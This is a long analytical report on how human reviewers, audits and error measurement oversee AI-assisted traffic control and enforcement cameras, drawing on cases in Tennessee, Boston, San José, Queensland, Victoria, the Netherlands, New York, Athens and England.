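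The system was still running a year after its launch. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that it had made 70 million decisions by then, with "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention". This appears to restate the earlier 98% figure, which counts corrections by software rules and not by people. If so, it doesn't show how often operators had to step in.

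Later publications add little about the system's performance. The federal summary appeared in July 2026 but uses data that end in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), published that August, presents lessons from the project. It recommends confirming that sensors work before building a model on their data. In Tennessee, late construction had forced the developers to start with simulated data. It also recommends giving staff dashboards early, since even basic ones proved valuable for monitoring. The diversion advice came too late for the evaluation, and the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page describes the team as still working to launch the system for the parallel road.

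### Google's Green Light

Google's Project Green Light takes a much slower approach. Its software studies driving patterns from Google Maps and recommends changes to signal timings, such as making a green light a few seconds longer, but it does not control the lights. The City of Boston says its engineers assessed each recommendation for safety, feasibility and effectiveness before deciding whether to use it. The Seattle Department of Transportation describes a similar process, in which staff review and make the changes, monitor the results and reverse a change if necessary.

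This puts a human in the loop, and the engineers have real mistakes to catch. Google does not receive the city's signal plans, so the software infers from vehicle movements which approaches get a green together. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, it occasionally gets this wrong, especially at complex junctions. Each recommendation page therefore shows how the software has inferred the signals work. This is more useful than a confidence score because an engineer who knows the junction can see a mistaken assumption before she considers the advice.

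Futurism, summarising interviews in Scientific American, reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored the software's recommendations. They had to set some lights by hand to favour bus routes or keep commuters out of residential streets, goals the software did not take into account. Seattle reversed one change that Google had recommended, according to the same report. These accounts are second-hand and give no figures, so they cannot show how often the advice is wrong.

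Frequent rejections suggest that the review is genuine, as they did for Aventura's police officers, but in Tennessee they would have counted as a failure to meet the goals. The reasons for rejections help separate software faults that Google could fix, such as misreading a junction, from choices that the city should keep making for itself, such as whether to accept a delay to a bus.

Signal timing plans approved in advance cannot respond to new incidents such as crashes, so Boston's staff handle these separately. The City of Boston reports that its traffic management centre typically makes more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month, in addition to the 81 conventional retimings it had carried out that fiscal year.

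### Green lights for buses in San José

The City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory*, a public register of the AI systems the city uses, includes bus-priority software from the company LYT. The software tracks buses by GPS, predicts when each one will reach the next junction and sends a priority request to the traffic signal controller there. When the city wrote the entry, the system covered 121 of 122 junctions on two bus routes.

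The City of San José's assessment form offered several levels of autonomy, including one for systems that operate automatically but let a person override any individual action. The register lists the bus priority system at a level with less oversight, as one that "operates automatically with occasional retrospective reviews by humans". Staff can watch priority requests as they happen and can turn the whole system off, after which buses wait at lights as they did before. The city considered having staff watch the buses and request each green by hand, but judged that unfeasible.

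City staff acknowledged in the register that operators and residents "won't know when something is not working with the system", but would notice if a bus waited a long time or a signal began to flash. The city should therefore find out when a bus doesn't get a green it needs, but probably not when the software gives an unnecessary one. For example, if GPS drift led the software to expect a bus that had already gone through, people on the side road would wait longer, but the bus passengers would have no reason to complain.

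San José recognised longer waits on side streets as a risk, but it defined the system's effectiveness as the change in bus travel times. The vendor, LYT, judges its model by the average error in predicted arrival times, according to the city's *AI System review*. Neither measure includes waits on side streets, so a model could predict arrivals perfectly and still delay pedestrians there.

Auditors can get a login to the portal run by LYT, the vendor, which shows bus locations, predicted arrival times and the status of priority requests. This is better than no access, but LYT controls the portal. LYT also retrains its model every week, so an auditor investigating a delay from three months ago needs to know which version was running then, and there have been about a dozen newer versions since.

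In February 2026 the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan announced that the city had extended the system to all bus routes (*City of San José Announces 20% Faster Bus Trips Citywide Using AI*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive counts 24 routes and reports that the two-route pilot had halved the time buses spent at red lights. Passengers benefit considerably, but the expansion also changes the risk to everyone else. On a road where buses make 40 requests an hour and the signals have a 90-second cycle, every cycle receives one request on average. Delays that were negligible on a quiet route could then become permanent, so the city has good reason to measure side-road waits before and after each expansion.

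San José's software only requests priority, and the controller's ordinary timings run the junction the rest of the time. Surtrac, the adaptive system in Pittsburgh, controls the lights continuously. Turning it off therefore changes how the whole junction operates, so the city needs a fallback plan that still suits current traffic. If engineers have not updated that plan for five years, operators may hesitate to use it even when they suspect a fault.

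### Overrides and faults

The cities' headline figures mostly measure movement, such as faster buses and shorter waits at red lights. Tennessee is a partial exception, because it reports crashes and warnings, and average travel times on Interstate 24 barely changed. Figures on human intervention are much scarcer. Of these deployments, only Interstate 24 has a detailed published count of corrections, and it covers corrections made by software rules. Manchester's engineers "often" ignored advice and Seattle reversed a change, but neither account gives a rate.

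Systems that look equally good are hard to compare by travel times alone. Suppose two cities each report that buses are 20% faster. In the first, operators switched the software off three times last year, each time for roadworks. In the second, they switched it off three times a week because side roads kept filling up. The second city has either a worse system or more attentive operators, and residents cannot tell which from the travel times.

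The necessary records should be easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues already calculated the share of decisions that each guard changed, separately by direction and for peak hours. An agency could publish the same table every month and add the number of operator overrides and the reasons for them, the hours spent in fallback, and the hours a sensor was out of service.

A month without overrides could mean that the software made no serious mistakes, or that nobody was watching. The agency could tell the difference by occasionally staging a harmless fault, such as a simulated sensor failure on the operator's screen, and recording how long it took someone to notice.

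## Official audits of AI camera programmes

Agencies seldom publish how often people reject the output of their traffic AI, but public auditors can demand the records. Two Australian state auditors have reported on cameras that detect phones and unworn seatbelts, the Queensland Audit Office in September 2025 and Victoria's VAGO in June 2026. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, a study of cars that scan number plates to find unpaid parking. Checking a parking payment is a different task from spotting a phone, but of the three bodies, only the Dutch authority estimated how many fines are wrong.

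### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The Queensland auditors asked how well the state manages the ethical risks of AI, such as unfair results, loss of privacy and unclear responsibility. They examined the government's general policy and two systems at the Department of Transport and Main Roads: the phone and seatbelt cameras, and a staff chatbot called QChat. They interviewed officials, read internal documents, analysed programme data and consulted two outside experts. They did not assess whether the systems themselves were ethical.

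Their report includes counts for each stage of the camera programme in 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assesses a photograph | 208.4 million | |
| The vendor's staff review the assessment | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| The state's revenue office reviews a potential offence | 137,000 | 5% |
| The office issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% |

One vehicle can produce more than one assessment, because the software can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The fines include some that the state later withdrew, but the auditors do not say how many.

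The 1.3% measures how much work the software saves. At five seconds each, checking every assessment by hand would take about 290,000 hours a year, or roughly 160 full-time staff. Checking 2.7 million takes about 3,750 hours, or two staff. But the 1.3% does not measure how many offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that nobody at the vendor reviewed.

The 5% is less damning for the AI than it looks because offences are rare. The vendor's staff rejected about 19 of every 20 assessments they checked. If those rejections were correct, the software wrongly flagged about 2.56 million of some 208 million innocent assessments, so it cleared almost 99% of them even though most of its flags were wrong.

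The proportion also depends on how cautiously the vendor sets the software. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's work while the vendor improves its accuracy. A stricter setting would raise the 5% but might also miss more offenders.

If the state had fined drivers on the software's flag alone, it could have issued more than 20 times as many fines. The vendor's staff screen out most of the flagged cases that don't lead to fines, although public discussion of human review tends to focus on the official who makes the final decision.

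The 83% figure indicates that this official's review changes many outcomes. The revenue office rejected about 23,000 potential offences, or 63 a day, that someone at the vendor had already accepted. But the auditors do not break down the reasons, so we cannot tell how many rejections involved an unreadable number plate and how many involved a different problem, such as a wallet that the vendor's reviewer mistook for a phone.

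The two groups of reviewers also have very different expectations, because most images at the vendor lead to no further action, while five in six at the revenue office lead to a fine. Experiments on rare and common targets suggest that the vendor's reviewers may become too reluctant to report an offence, and the revenue office's possibly too willing, though nobody has tested this on the Queensland staff.

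Two people at the revenue office review every potential offence. The auditors do not explain whether the second reviewer sees the first one's decision. A reviewer who sees an earlier decision is more likely to repeat a mistake in it.

The vendor's reviewers also see only part of each photograph, because software crops it to hide people's identities and irrelevant details. This protects drivers' privacy, but the crop could remove something that explains what a driver is holding. The revenue office's second review partly guards against wrong fines, but it doesn't cover offences that a vendor employee rejects because of a poor crop.

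### Weekly checks and a missing risk assessment

Each week the Queensland transport department checks that the AI's results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. Every quarter it meets the vendor to discuss performance targets, and the revenue office contributes feedback. The auditors welcomed these arrangements but published no accuracy rates from them.

A high rate of agreement can overstate accuracy. Suppose the department checks 1,000 images, and the software and the human assessor agree on 990. If both mistook a wallet for a phone in 15 of those 990, the agreement rate would still be 99%. The department could expose such errors with staged photographs, and it would also need to check images that the software did not flag.

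The auditors mainly criticised the department for not carrying out a full ethical risk assessment. Since September 2024, state policy has required agencies to assess each AI system using an ethical framework. The government offers one called the Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment (FAIRA), which covers Australia's eight AI ethics principles, including fairness and the right to contest a decision. It also covers an AI system's effects on vulnerable groups.

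The cameras were already in use when the policy began. The department had assessed their effects on privacy, and that work also touched on discrimination and accountability, but a year later it still had not done the wider assessment or compiled a central list of its AI systems. The Queensland Audit Office therefore concluded that the department was not managing some of the risks effectively, even though the programme had an oversight board, clear roles and several layers of human review.

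This finding concerns missing analysis and does not show that the cameras fine the wrong people. The analysis could still matter. For example, a dark seatbelt is probably harder to see against dark clothing, so the software might wrongly flag belted people in dark clothes more often than others. Reviewers would reject many of those flags, but the few mistakes they missed would fall mostly on the same group, and the programme's totals would not show this.

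The government's guidance also contributed to the delay. It recommended starting a FAIRA as early as possible but did not specify whether agencies should apply it to systems already in use. The auditors asked the department that wrote the policy to clarify this, and it agreed.

The agencies accepted all seven recommendations. The transport department said it would complete assessments of the cameras and QChat by 31 December 2025. Queensland Treasury, which includes the revenue office, replied that it already requires a FAIRA before introducing an AI product into its own environment. That rule may not cover the camera software, which an outside vendor runs under a contract with the transport department, even though Treasury staff decide fines based on what the software flags.

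### Victoria's finding that the review works

The Victorian auditors had a different main question, whether the cameras improve road safety. They also examined how the Department of Justice and Community Safety, Victoria Police and the contractor Jenoptik run the programme. They read documents, interviewed staff and watched Jenoptik's employees check images. The work took 11 months.

Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles and police issued 188,493 infringements, about one for every 167 vehicles. According to VAGO, around 45% of the infringements were for mobile devices and 55% for seatbelts.

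In Queensland, only about one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. Part of this gap arises because Queensland counts assessments instead of vehicles. But even if every vehicle accounted for two assessments, only about one vehicle in 900 would have led to a fine. Drivers may behave differently in the two states, the police may choose different kinds of road, or one state's software and reviewers may be stricter. The totals do not show how much each factor contributes, so they cannot be used to judge which programme is more accurate.

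The auditors found that Victoria's process for checking images and issuing infringements was working as intended and reduced the risk of an incorrect fine. Jenoptik checks the images repeatedly, and police staff can ask a supervisor about difficult cases. The police staff follow the same procedures as for other traffic cameras.

Jenoptik's staff can reject an image if they are unsure whether it shows an offence, for example because the object in the driver's hand may not be a phone. Jenoptik and the police meet to discuss trends in these low-confidence images, and Jenoptik uses the police's decisions to improve its procedures. This feedback is useful because early reviewers learn how final reviewers judged similar images.

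The finding deserves some weight because the auditors watched the work rather than relying only on a written procedure. But their published methods do not include an independent second review of a sample of images, so they did not measure how often reviewers were wrong. Employees may also take more care when an auditor is watching. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the process is well designed than that it is accurate in routine use.

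### Performance figures from the contractor

The department judges Jenoptik's performance against targets set in the company's contract. Of the 21 in use, three concern speed, eight concern the performance of the cameras, the AI and the human review, and ten concern compliance. The department checks the results for some targets itself by sampling Jenoptik's data, but accepts the company's own figures for others without verifying them.

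VAGO does not identify the targets for which the department checks the figures, so the department may be taking the accuracy of the human review on trust. Jenoptik uses a subcontractor for part of the verification, so it may itself depend on another firm's records.

A supplier can report a misleading result without inventing data. Suppose its staff judge 1,000 images and get 60 wrong, which is 94% accuracy against a target of 95%. If the supplier leaves out 200 unclear images that account for 40 of the errors, it can report 20 errors in 800, or 97.5% accuracy. The calculation is correct, but it omits the images on which people most need to be careful. An outside check would have to examine which images the supplier counted as well as its arithmetic.

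The department accepted a recommendation to verify the data independently wherever Jenoptik reports on its own performance.

### The missing record of the software version

The department hires a third company to test proposed changes to Jenoptik's AI, which separates testing from daily operation. In March 2024 the department approved a change after such tests, and Jenoptik tried the change on two cameras. The department has no records of what happened after May 2024. As a result, it could not be certain which version of the software was in use from March 2024 onwards.

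This lasted until December 2025, when the department approved another version and Jenoptik installed it on all the cameras. The uncertainty therefore covers about two-thirds of the 27 months for which the auditors counted vehicles and infringements.

The gap may not matter much to a driver contesting a fine, because a police employee examined the photograph and a court can do the same. It matters more to anyone measuring the programme's effect. According to a government website that VAGO cites, the share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell from 0.69% in July to September 2023 to 0.47% in the same months of 2025. If those figures come from the cameras, as seems likely, a change in the software could have caused some of the recorded fall.

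If the true rate stayed at 0.77%, cameras that detected 90% of offences would show a rate of 0.69%. A new version that detected only 61% would show 0.47%, and the programme would seem to have cut offending by almost a third.

There is no evidence that this happened, but survey results make the possibility harder to dismiss. VAGO reports surveys in which the share of people who admitted using a phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024, while improper seatbelt use by drivers rose from 2.2% to 3.0%. People's answers may be unreliable, and the surveys cover a different period. The auditors call the evidence on behaviour mixed but do not connect it with the missing version record.

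The department could have avoided the problem by storing a version number with every image. It could also have compared the two trial cameras with others at similar sites to see whether the new software found more offences or just produced more flags. The auditors thought it was too soon to tell whether the December 2025 version had improved performance.

### Deletion rules and later checks

Victoria's privacy regulations set different deadlines for deleting images that do not show an offence.

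| What happened to the image | Deadline after the camera took it |
|---|---|
| The AI rejected it | 24 hours |
| A person rejected it later in the process | 30 days |
| The department or Jenoptik needs it for monitoring | Six months |

More than 31 million of the vehicles the cameras photographed did not lead to an infringement, so the limits protect many people. They also make missed offences and wrong rejections harder to find.

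The department and Jenoptik both broke the rules. The department had kept some images for more than six months while checking the AI's accuracy, and others in emails asking Jenoptik to explain its decisions. One of the department's procedures allowed staff to keep images indefinitely if they were using them to improve the AI. Jenoptik's backup system stored images for seven years. The company changed it in February 2026 because of the audit.

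The department blamed part of its breach on an earlier request for information from VAGO, which was auditing revenue from fines. Officials kept evidence for that audit, and another audit then criticised them for keeping it. The department said it did not know it could refuse the request. VAGO replied that the department had never warned it about the deadline, and that there was no evidence the department had considered the rule.

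Six months is long enough to look for missed offences, but checking for bias takes longer because there are fewer relevant cases. If the department examines 2,000 rejected images a month and finds one missed offence in every 500, it will have 24 after six months. If 16 of those involved people in dark clothing and 8 involved people in light clothing, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if both groups were the same size. If the same pattern continued for three years, the counts would be 96 and 48, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

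The department could collect those three years of results without keeping the photographs. For each sampled photograph, it could record the camera, software version, lighting, relevant clothing and reviewer's conclusion, then delete the photograph. The written record would be much less intrusive, but nobody could use it to answer questions the reviewers had not thought to ask.

The department also could not run new software on old pictures. In 2026 it might want to know whether the December 2025 version would have caught offences that the 2024 version missed, but it should have deleted the relevant images by then. Staged photographs of volunteers would help, although they cannot reproduce the variety of real traffic. Legislators could let the department keep a small random sample of images for long-term testing, with strict limits on who can open it. That seems a reasonable exception to a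 good rule, but the department should have asked for it openly instead of writing it into an internal procedure.

The cameras' locations could also lead to unequal treatment, which better image review would not detect. Police classed 90% of the recommended sites as having a history of relevant crashes, but 15 of the 33 sites the auditors sampled had no crash records in the police's system. An outside evaluation due to finish in May 2027 will examine whether the programme distributes cameras fairly between cities and regional areas.

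The auditors concluded that the programme's contribution to road safety was unclear. The department had not collected figures beforehand on deaths and injuries linked to phones or seatbelts. It only partly accepted a recommendation to measure these outcomes and report on them regularly. The agencies fully accepted the other four recommendations, including one to stop keeping images longer than the law allows.

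### How the Dutch authority estimated wrong fines

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use scan cars to enforce paid parking. Cameras on the cars photograph parked vehicles, and software reads each number plate and looks it up in a national register of permits and payments. If the system finds a valid parking right, it deletes the data and photographs immediately. Otherwise it forwards the case to a person. Any resulting penalty, commonly called a parking fine, is legally an extra tax assessment with a cost charge of up to €78.80.

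The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sent questions to ten municipalities in January 2025 and also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. These municipalities issued about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The authority used population to extrapolate the reported figures to the 40 largest municipalities, with an uncertainty margin of about 20%.

| Yearly estimate for the Netherlands | Number |
|---|---|
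| Scans | 250 to 375 million |
| Fines | 3 to 5 million |
| Objections | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000 to 450,000 |

Drivers win about 60% of their objections. Most people who receive a fine do not object, so upheld objections amount to about 10% of all fines. The authority puts the share of unjustified fines at more than 10%, because it assumes that some people pay a wrong fine without objecting. With 3 to 5 million fines a year, 10% is 300,000 to 500,000.

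The study also gives a higher figure, which is best treated as an illustration. On average, 1,000 scans led to 11 fines, 2 objections and 1 upheld objection. Nobody counted the drivers who were wrongly fined but did not object, and the authority supposes there was one for every 1,000 scans. Adding these drivers to the upheld objections, it gets about 750,000 wrong fines in 370 million scans, which it calculates as 15% of the total.

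Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because the national total depends heavily on how much weight the largest cities receive. The number of fines equalled 55% and 80% of the population in two of the largest cities, but between 5% and about 40% in five medium-sized ones. For some municipalities, the count of upheld objections also includes fines that officials cancelled for other reasons.

The outcome of an objection also depends on who decides it. If a driver pays for parking but mistypes one digit of the number plate, a lenient municipality might cancel the fine and a strict one might uphold it, even though the camera and the reviewer did the same thing in both cases. Six of the nine municipalities that described their arrangements outsource enforcement, collection, objections and IT. Sometimes one company performs all these tasks, so it may decide objections to fines that its own staff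 issued.

The authority's claim that scan cars have sharply increased the share of fines that are unjustified goes further than its data. Earlier in the same study, it acknowledges that the data are too incomplete for a comparison with enforcement without scan cars. The number of wrong fines has plausibly increased because the cars check far more vehicles, but this could happen without an increase in their share.

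The authority recommends that agencies measure mistakes by the false discovery rate, which is the percentage of fines that are unjustified. In its illustration, only 0.2% of scans lead to a wrong fine, which makes the system seem almost perfect. Even if all of Queensland's 114,000 fines had been wrong, they would have amounted to only about 0.05% of the AI's assessments.

### What a parking reviewer cannot see

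The Dutch municipalities in the study organise the human check in three ways. Four decide entirely from an office, three send an officer to the car when the office reviewer is in doubt, and two always send an officer before issuing a fine.

An office reviewer sees several photographs of the vehicle and the software's reading of its number plate. The screen often also shows the car's registered colour and model, and its history of parking or fines. If the photographs show a red van but the register lists a blue hatchback, the software has probably misread the plate. The reviewer then decides whether to issue a fine.

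Employers set no time limit for this decision, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5, cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. At 24 images a minute, a reviewer would have 2.5 seconds for each. The time per case may be longer because some cases include several images.

More time would not always help the reviewer, because the photographs a scan car takes as it drives past may not show enough to decide the case. If a driver has carried a box into a shop, the photographs may show only an unattended van, and the reviewer cannot tell that someone is unloading it. An officer on the street could walk round the van, notice the open door on the far side and wait a minute.

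Disabled parking permits cause a similar problem. The standard permit is a paper card behind the windscreen. It is tied to a person rather than a number plate, so the register may show no parking right for the car. If glare or the camera's angle hides the card, even a conscientious reviewer may fine someone who was entitled to park. An app lets permit holders link up to three number plates to their permit, but they need a digital identity and the skills to use it.

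A photograph normally shows whether a driver is holding a phone, but it may not show whether a parked car has an exemption. The Dutch estimate of more than 10% therefore cannot be applied to traffic cameras in Queensland or Victoria. The closest parallel is a driver with a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt, where the law allows one, because even a perfect photograph would show the missing belt but not the exemption.

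Repeated scanning can turn one mistake into several fines before the driver hears about the first. In one case, a municipality failed to save a driver's new number plate correctly, and the driver received nine incorrect fines and a wheel clamp. Each fine could have looked correct to its reviewer, because the register showed no permit for the new plate.

Some municipalities use an automatic limit, which the authority calls a circuit breaker, to stop further fines or alert a person. One allows three fines in two weeks before someone has to investigate, which would have helped this driver. Another allows up to five a day, so a driver could receive 15 in less than three days. Some suppliers also recheck payments at night, in case the register was unavailable when the car passed.

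The people responsible for these systems often lack the figures needed to find such errors. The study reproduces an example of the reports a municipality can require from its parking company. The example lists about 20 items, including the car's average speed, scans per hour and the number of follow-ups needed to produce one fine, but not the number of objections upheld. Only one municipality in the survey said it had audited its scan cars both internally and externally.

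Drivers also receive little help in finding mistakes. At the time of the survey, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in its fines, and most did not tell drivers that they could ask for the photographs. Seven still required drivers to pay while their objection was pending, though some later changed this. These practices probably discourage objections, which would make the number upheld a less complete count of errors.

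The authority recommended regular audits, better circuit breakers, and either longer payment periods or suspending payment during an objection. It also asked every municipality using scan cars to list them in the national algorithm register and announced a check for 1 July 2026. Its study was not a compliance investigation and named no participating municipality, so none had to answer the findings publicly, unlike the Australian agencies.

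### Why the error rate of the reviewers is still unknown

The three inquiries measured different things.

| | What the inquiry measured | What it leaves unknown about the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | How many cases reached each stage | Whether each approval or rejection was right |
| Victoria | Whether the agencies had a sound process and followed it | How often the process led to a wrong decision |
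| Netherlands | How many objections succeeded | Wrong fines without an objection, and cases that reviewers wrongly dropped |

Stage counts are especially easy to mistake for error rates. The following invented scenarios both fit the Queensland revenue office's published figures exactly.

| | Reviewers make no mistakes | Reviewers make many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders fined | 114,000 | 108,000 |
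| Innocent drivers fined | 0 | 6,000 |
| Offenders let off | 0 | 12,000 |
| Innocent drivers let off | 23,000 | 11,000 |

In both columns, the office reviews 137,000 cases and issues 114,000 fines. In the second, it fines more than a third of the innocent drivers whose images it receives. An auditor could tell the two apart only by working out the correct decision in a sample of cases.

The Dutch objections come closer to this because someone looks at the case again. But an upheld objection does not always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. If no photograph showed the disabled permit, the reviewer may have made the best decision the evidence allowed. The fine was still wrong, and the municipality should count it as an error of the whole process. More reviewer training would not have prevented it, but sending an officer to the car might have.

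For a camera programme like Queensland's, auditors would need to draw random samples of the fines, the cases each group of reviewers rejected, and the images the AI did not flag. Experienced people who did not know the original decisions would then judge the sampled cases and images again. If they examined 1,000 fined cases and found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%, or very roughly 1,500 to 3,500 wrong fines a year.

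Auditors would need a much larger sample to check the images that the AI did not flag. If one in 10,000 of these contained an offence, Queensland's software would have missed more than 20,000 offences in 2024, but a sample of 1,000 images would probably contain none. Auditors would have to examine about 100,000 images to find ten offences, which would take around 140 hours at five seconds per image. They could reduce this time by concentrating on images that the software had only narrowly rejected.

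## Investigations of individual failures

The auditors in Queensland and Victoria examined whole camera programmes but could not say how often reviewers approve a wrong fine. Investigating a single failure does not reveal that rate either, but it can show how a known mistake got past the people who should have stopped it. The bus cameras in New York and the pilot traffic cameras in Athens use AI. England's variable speed-limit cameras and the signals at an Illinois level crossing do not, but they failed in ways that could easily affect an AI system too.

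### Wrong settings that reviewers passed

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has fitted more than a thousand buses with cameras from the company Hayden AI, whose software looks for vehicles blocking bus lanes. The city's transport department is then meant to provide a human check. Rose (2025) writes in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus lanes* that someone watches the video of each alleged violation before deciding whether to issue a ticket.

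In 2024 the cameras on two bus routes produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 went to vehicles in legal parking spaces. Parking zones interrupt the bus lane along one route, and nobody had programmed the system to exempt cars in those zones. The other tickets, about 3,000, went out during a 60-day warning period, when drivers should not have had to pay.

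These two mistakes needed different checks. A reviewer who knew the kerb rules could have rejected the first kind from the picture. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, received a summons with a photograph that showed his car in a legal space, just before the line where the bus lane began. In the second kind, the video could show a car that was blocking the lane, so a reviewer would also have needed to know that the route was still in its warning period, which the video could not show. The ticketing software could have prevented the second kind more easily by refusing to issue a fine before a date that the city had entered separately.

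The city's transport department declined to explain how its reviewers missed the legally parked cars, or to say how many reviewers it has. According to NBC New York, the city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together produce more than 40,000 violations a day. The city would need about 48 people working seven hours a day to spend 30 seconds on each violation, or about eight to spend five seconds. Outsiders could therefore use the number of reviewers to estimate how much checking is possible, which may be one reason to publish it.

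George Han, a dermatologist, exposed the problem after he received about a dozen tickets for parking legally, three of them in one day. He first contested them in court, without much success, and got letters of apology only after a local television station covered his case. The ordinary appeal process therefore seems to have been a poor way to discover a fault that affected hundreds of people, perhaps because each ticket looked like a separate dispute.

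A count of tickets by location might have revealed the error sooner. If the software treats ten legal parking spaces as a bus lane, it will flag cars there day after day. Reviewers who see one video at a time, mixed with thousands from elsewhere, are unlikely to notice the pattern, but a supervisor with a map of the week's tickets probably would.

The MTA normally uses the warning period to find such glitches. This time, the timing of the warnings was also set wrongly, so the glitches led to fines during the weeks meant for finding them. An agency can avoid this by testing a new route with the ticketing system disconnected, as the Tennessee team did with its speed-limit signs.

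The MTA says it has corrected the settings, reversed all 3,800 violations and begun refunding payments. It could presumably find the affected drivers because the errors followed a pattern, such as including every ticket on a certain route before a certain date. A wrong setting can affect thousands of people within weeks, but the agency can find the errors with one search of its records and reverse them. If the software had instead occasionally mistaken shadows for cars, someone would have had to review every image again.

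Hayden AI's chief growth officer, Charley Territo, told Rose that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI" and were a configuration issue. He is probably right about the cause, since the software seems to have recognised the vehicles correctly and then applied the wrong rules to them. But that is a weak defence of the product, because the whole system produces the ticket. If so, a test of the image-recognition model alone would have found nothing wrong. A decision log for such a camera needs to record the version of the kerb map and the enforcement dates as well as the model version.

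Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* compares New York's failure with a similar one at the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District in California, which wrongly issued $110 tickets to some cars parked legally away from a bus stop. That agency also claimed that its staff reviewed the cases.

### Misread images in Athens

The 2026 reports from Athens describe software that misread pictures, but the human check seems to have worked better there. In a December 2025 interview, Greece's digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said that a fine reaches the driver's phone only after a police officer has confirmed the violation, and that it includes the photograph so the driver can spot a mistake (Proto Thema, *Papastergiou on road cameras*, 2025). According to Proto Thema, the pilot used AI cameras at eight high-risk points and cameras on ten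 buses to monitor bus lanes.

Senior police officials later told the Greek newspaper To Vima that a large share of the AI's detections were wrong. In one case, the system recorded a passenger without a seatbelt, but an officer who checked the image found no passenger in the car.

Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* describes police officers removing false violations before the real tickets go out, so it is doubtful that anyone had to pay for an empty seat, despite the headline. Most likely, the cameras flagged empty seats and the police rejected those flags. However, the article also mentions "automated notices" for empty seats and drivers who were "fined" because their dark shirts hid the seatbelt.

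The same article gives leaked figures for April and May, which the police have not confirmed.

| Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI cameras | About 13,000 |
| Reviewed by police | 5,500 |
| Rejected because they relied on average speed | 3,800 |
| Rejected for errors over phones, seatbelts and similar offences | 1,300 |
| Upheld | 400 |

The police had to drop 3,800 speeding cases, even if the speeds were right, because Greece has no legislation that allows fines based on a car's average speed between two points. Officers rejected 1,300 of the other 1,700 reviewed cases, or about 76%. To Vima reported from such figures that 90% to 95% of the recorded violations were incorrect, which is misleading because it includes the cases dropped for a legal reason. Carscoops gave an approval rate of 3%, which makes the result look worse still because it counts the 7,500 cases that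 nobody had yet reviewed as failures.

A 76% error rate among flags would be terrible if each flag led directly to a fine, but it is less remarkable for software whose flags go to a human reviewer. In Queensland, for example, the vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the assessments they checked. The two programmes count different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Athens software may be fairly typical and that people were surprised because they expected a flag to mean an offence.

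The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. Officers found that the software mistook dark objects for phones and misread gestures such as vaping or changing gear. Shadows and dark clothing also caused errors. If these reports are right, dark clothing was a problem for the cameras in Athens, while in Queensland it was only a possible problem.

The official account is much more favourable. The authorities confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May, and drivers filed 420 objections. Proto Thema's *More than 2400 digital traffic fines issued through Greece's smart camera system* (2026) gives the same figures. The state accepted 52 of the objections, about 12%, mostly because of medical emergencies. Those 52 cases are 2% of all the fines, compared with roughly 10% in the Dutch study of parking cars.

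The government presents the low rate of successful objections as evidence that the system is reliable, but the figures combine footage from the bus-lane cameras and the AI pilot. One undated report in To Vima describes the eight AI cameras as still on trial and not connected to the ticketing system. Unless it dates from an earlier stage, that report conflicts with the accounts that include the AI cameras in the fines. Since police upheld only 400 of the AI cases in the leaked figures, most of the 2,453 fines may have come from other cameras, in which case the low rate would be very weak evidence of the AI's reliability.

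Greek officials could settle the matter by publishing the counts for each type of camera, with the reason for every rejection. The leaked figures are more informative about rejections than Queensland's official ones, because they separate cases in which the software misread a picture from those in which the law did not allow a fine.

### A speed camera and a sign that disagreed

On some English motorways and major A-roads, overhead signs change the speed limit according to traffic, and cameras enforce the current limit. The cameras, a model called HADECS3X, do not use AI. From 2021 to 2025, a fault in how 154 of them interacted with the signs caused the cameras to wrongly record drivers as speeding about 2,650 times.

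Separate systems set the speed limit signs and run the cameras. According to Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra*, an Italian trade report, the camera needed about 17.33 seconds to register a change of limit, and the two systems had different limits when a limit changed and then quickly changed back. If a sign dropped from 60 to 40 mph and returned to 60 ten seconds later, a camera that simply ran 17.33 seconds behind would start enforcing 40 about seven seconds after the sign had returned to 60, and would record a driver who passed legally at 58. If the sign stayed at 40, the camera would miss a driver doing 58 during the first 17 seconds.

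The police did review the evidence. The government's guidance on the fault, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that the police decide whether to prosecute after examining what the camera has sent them. But an officer can't tell from a photograph of a car that the speed limit recorded with it is out of date. Tracy Westall, who led the official review, writes that the police rely on the integrity of the data they receive (quoted in Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas...* (2026)). To catch the error, the officer would have needed a separate record of what the sign showed at that second, timed by a clock synchronized with the camera's.

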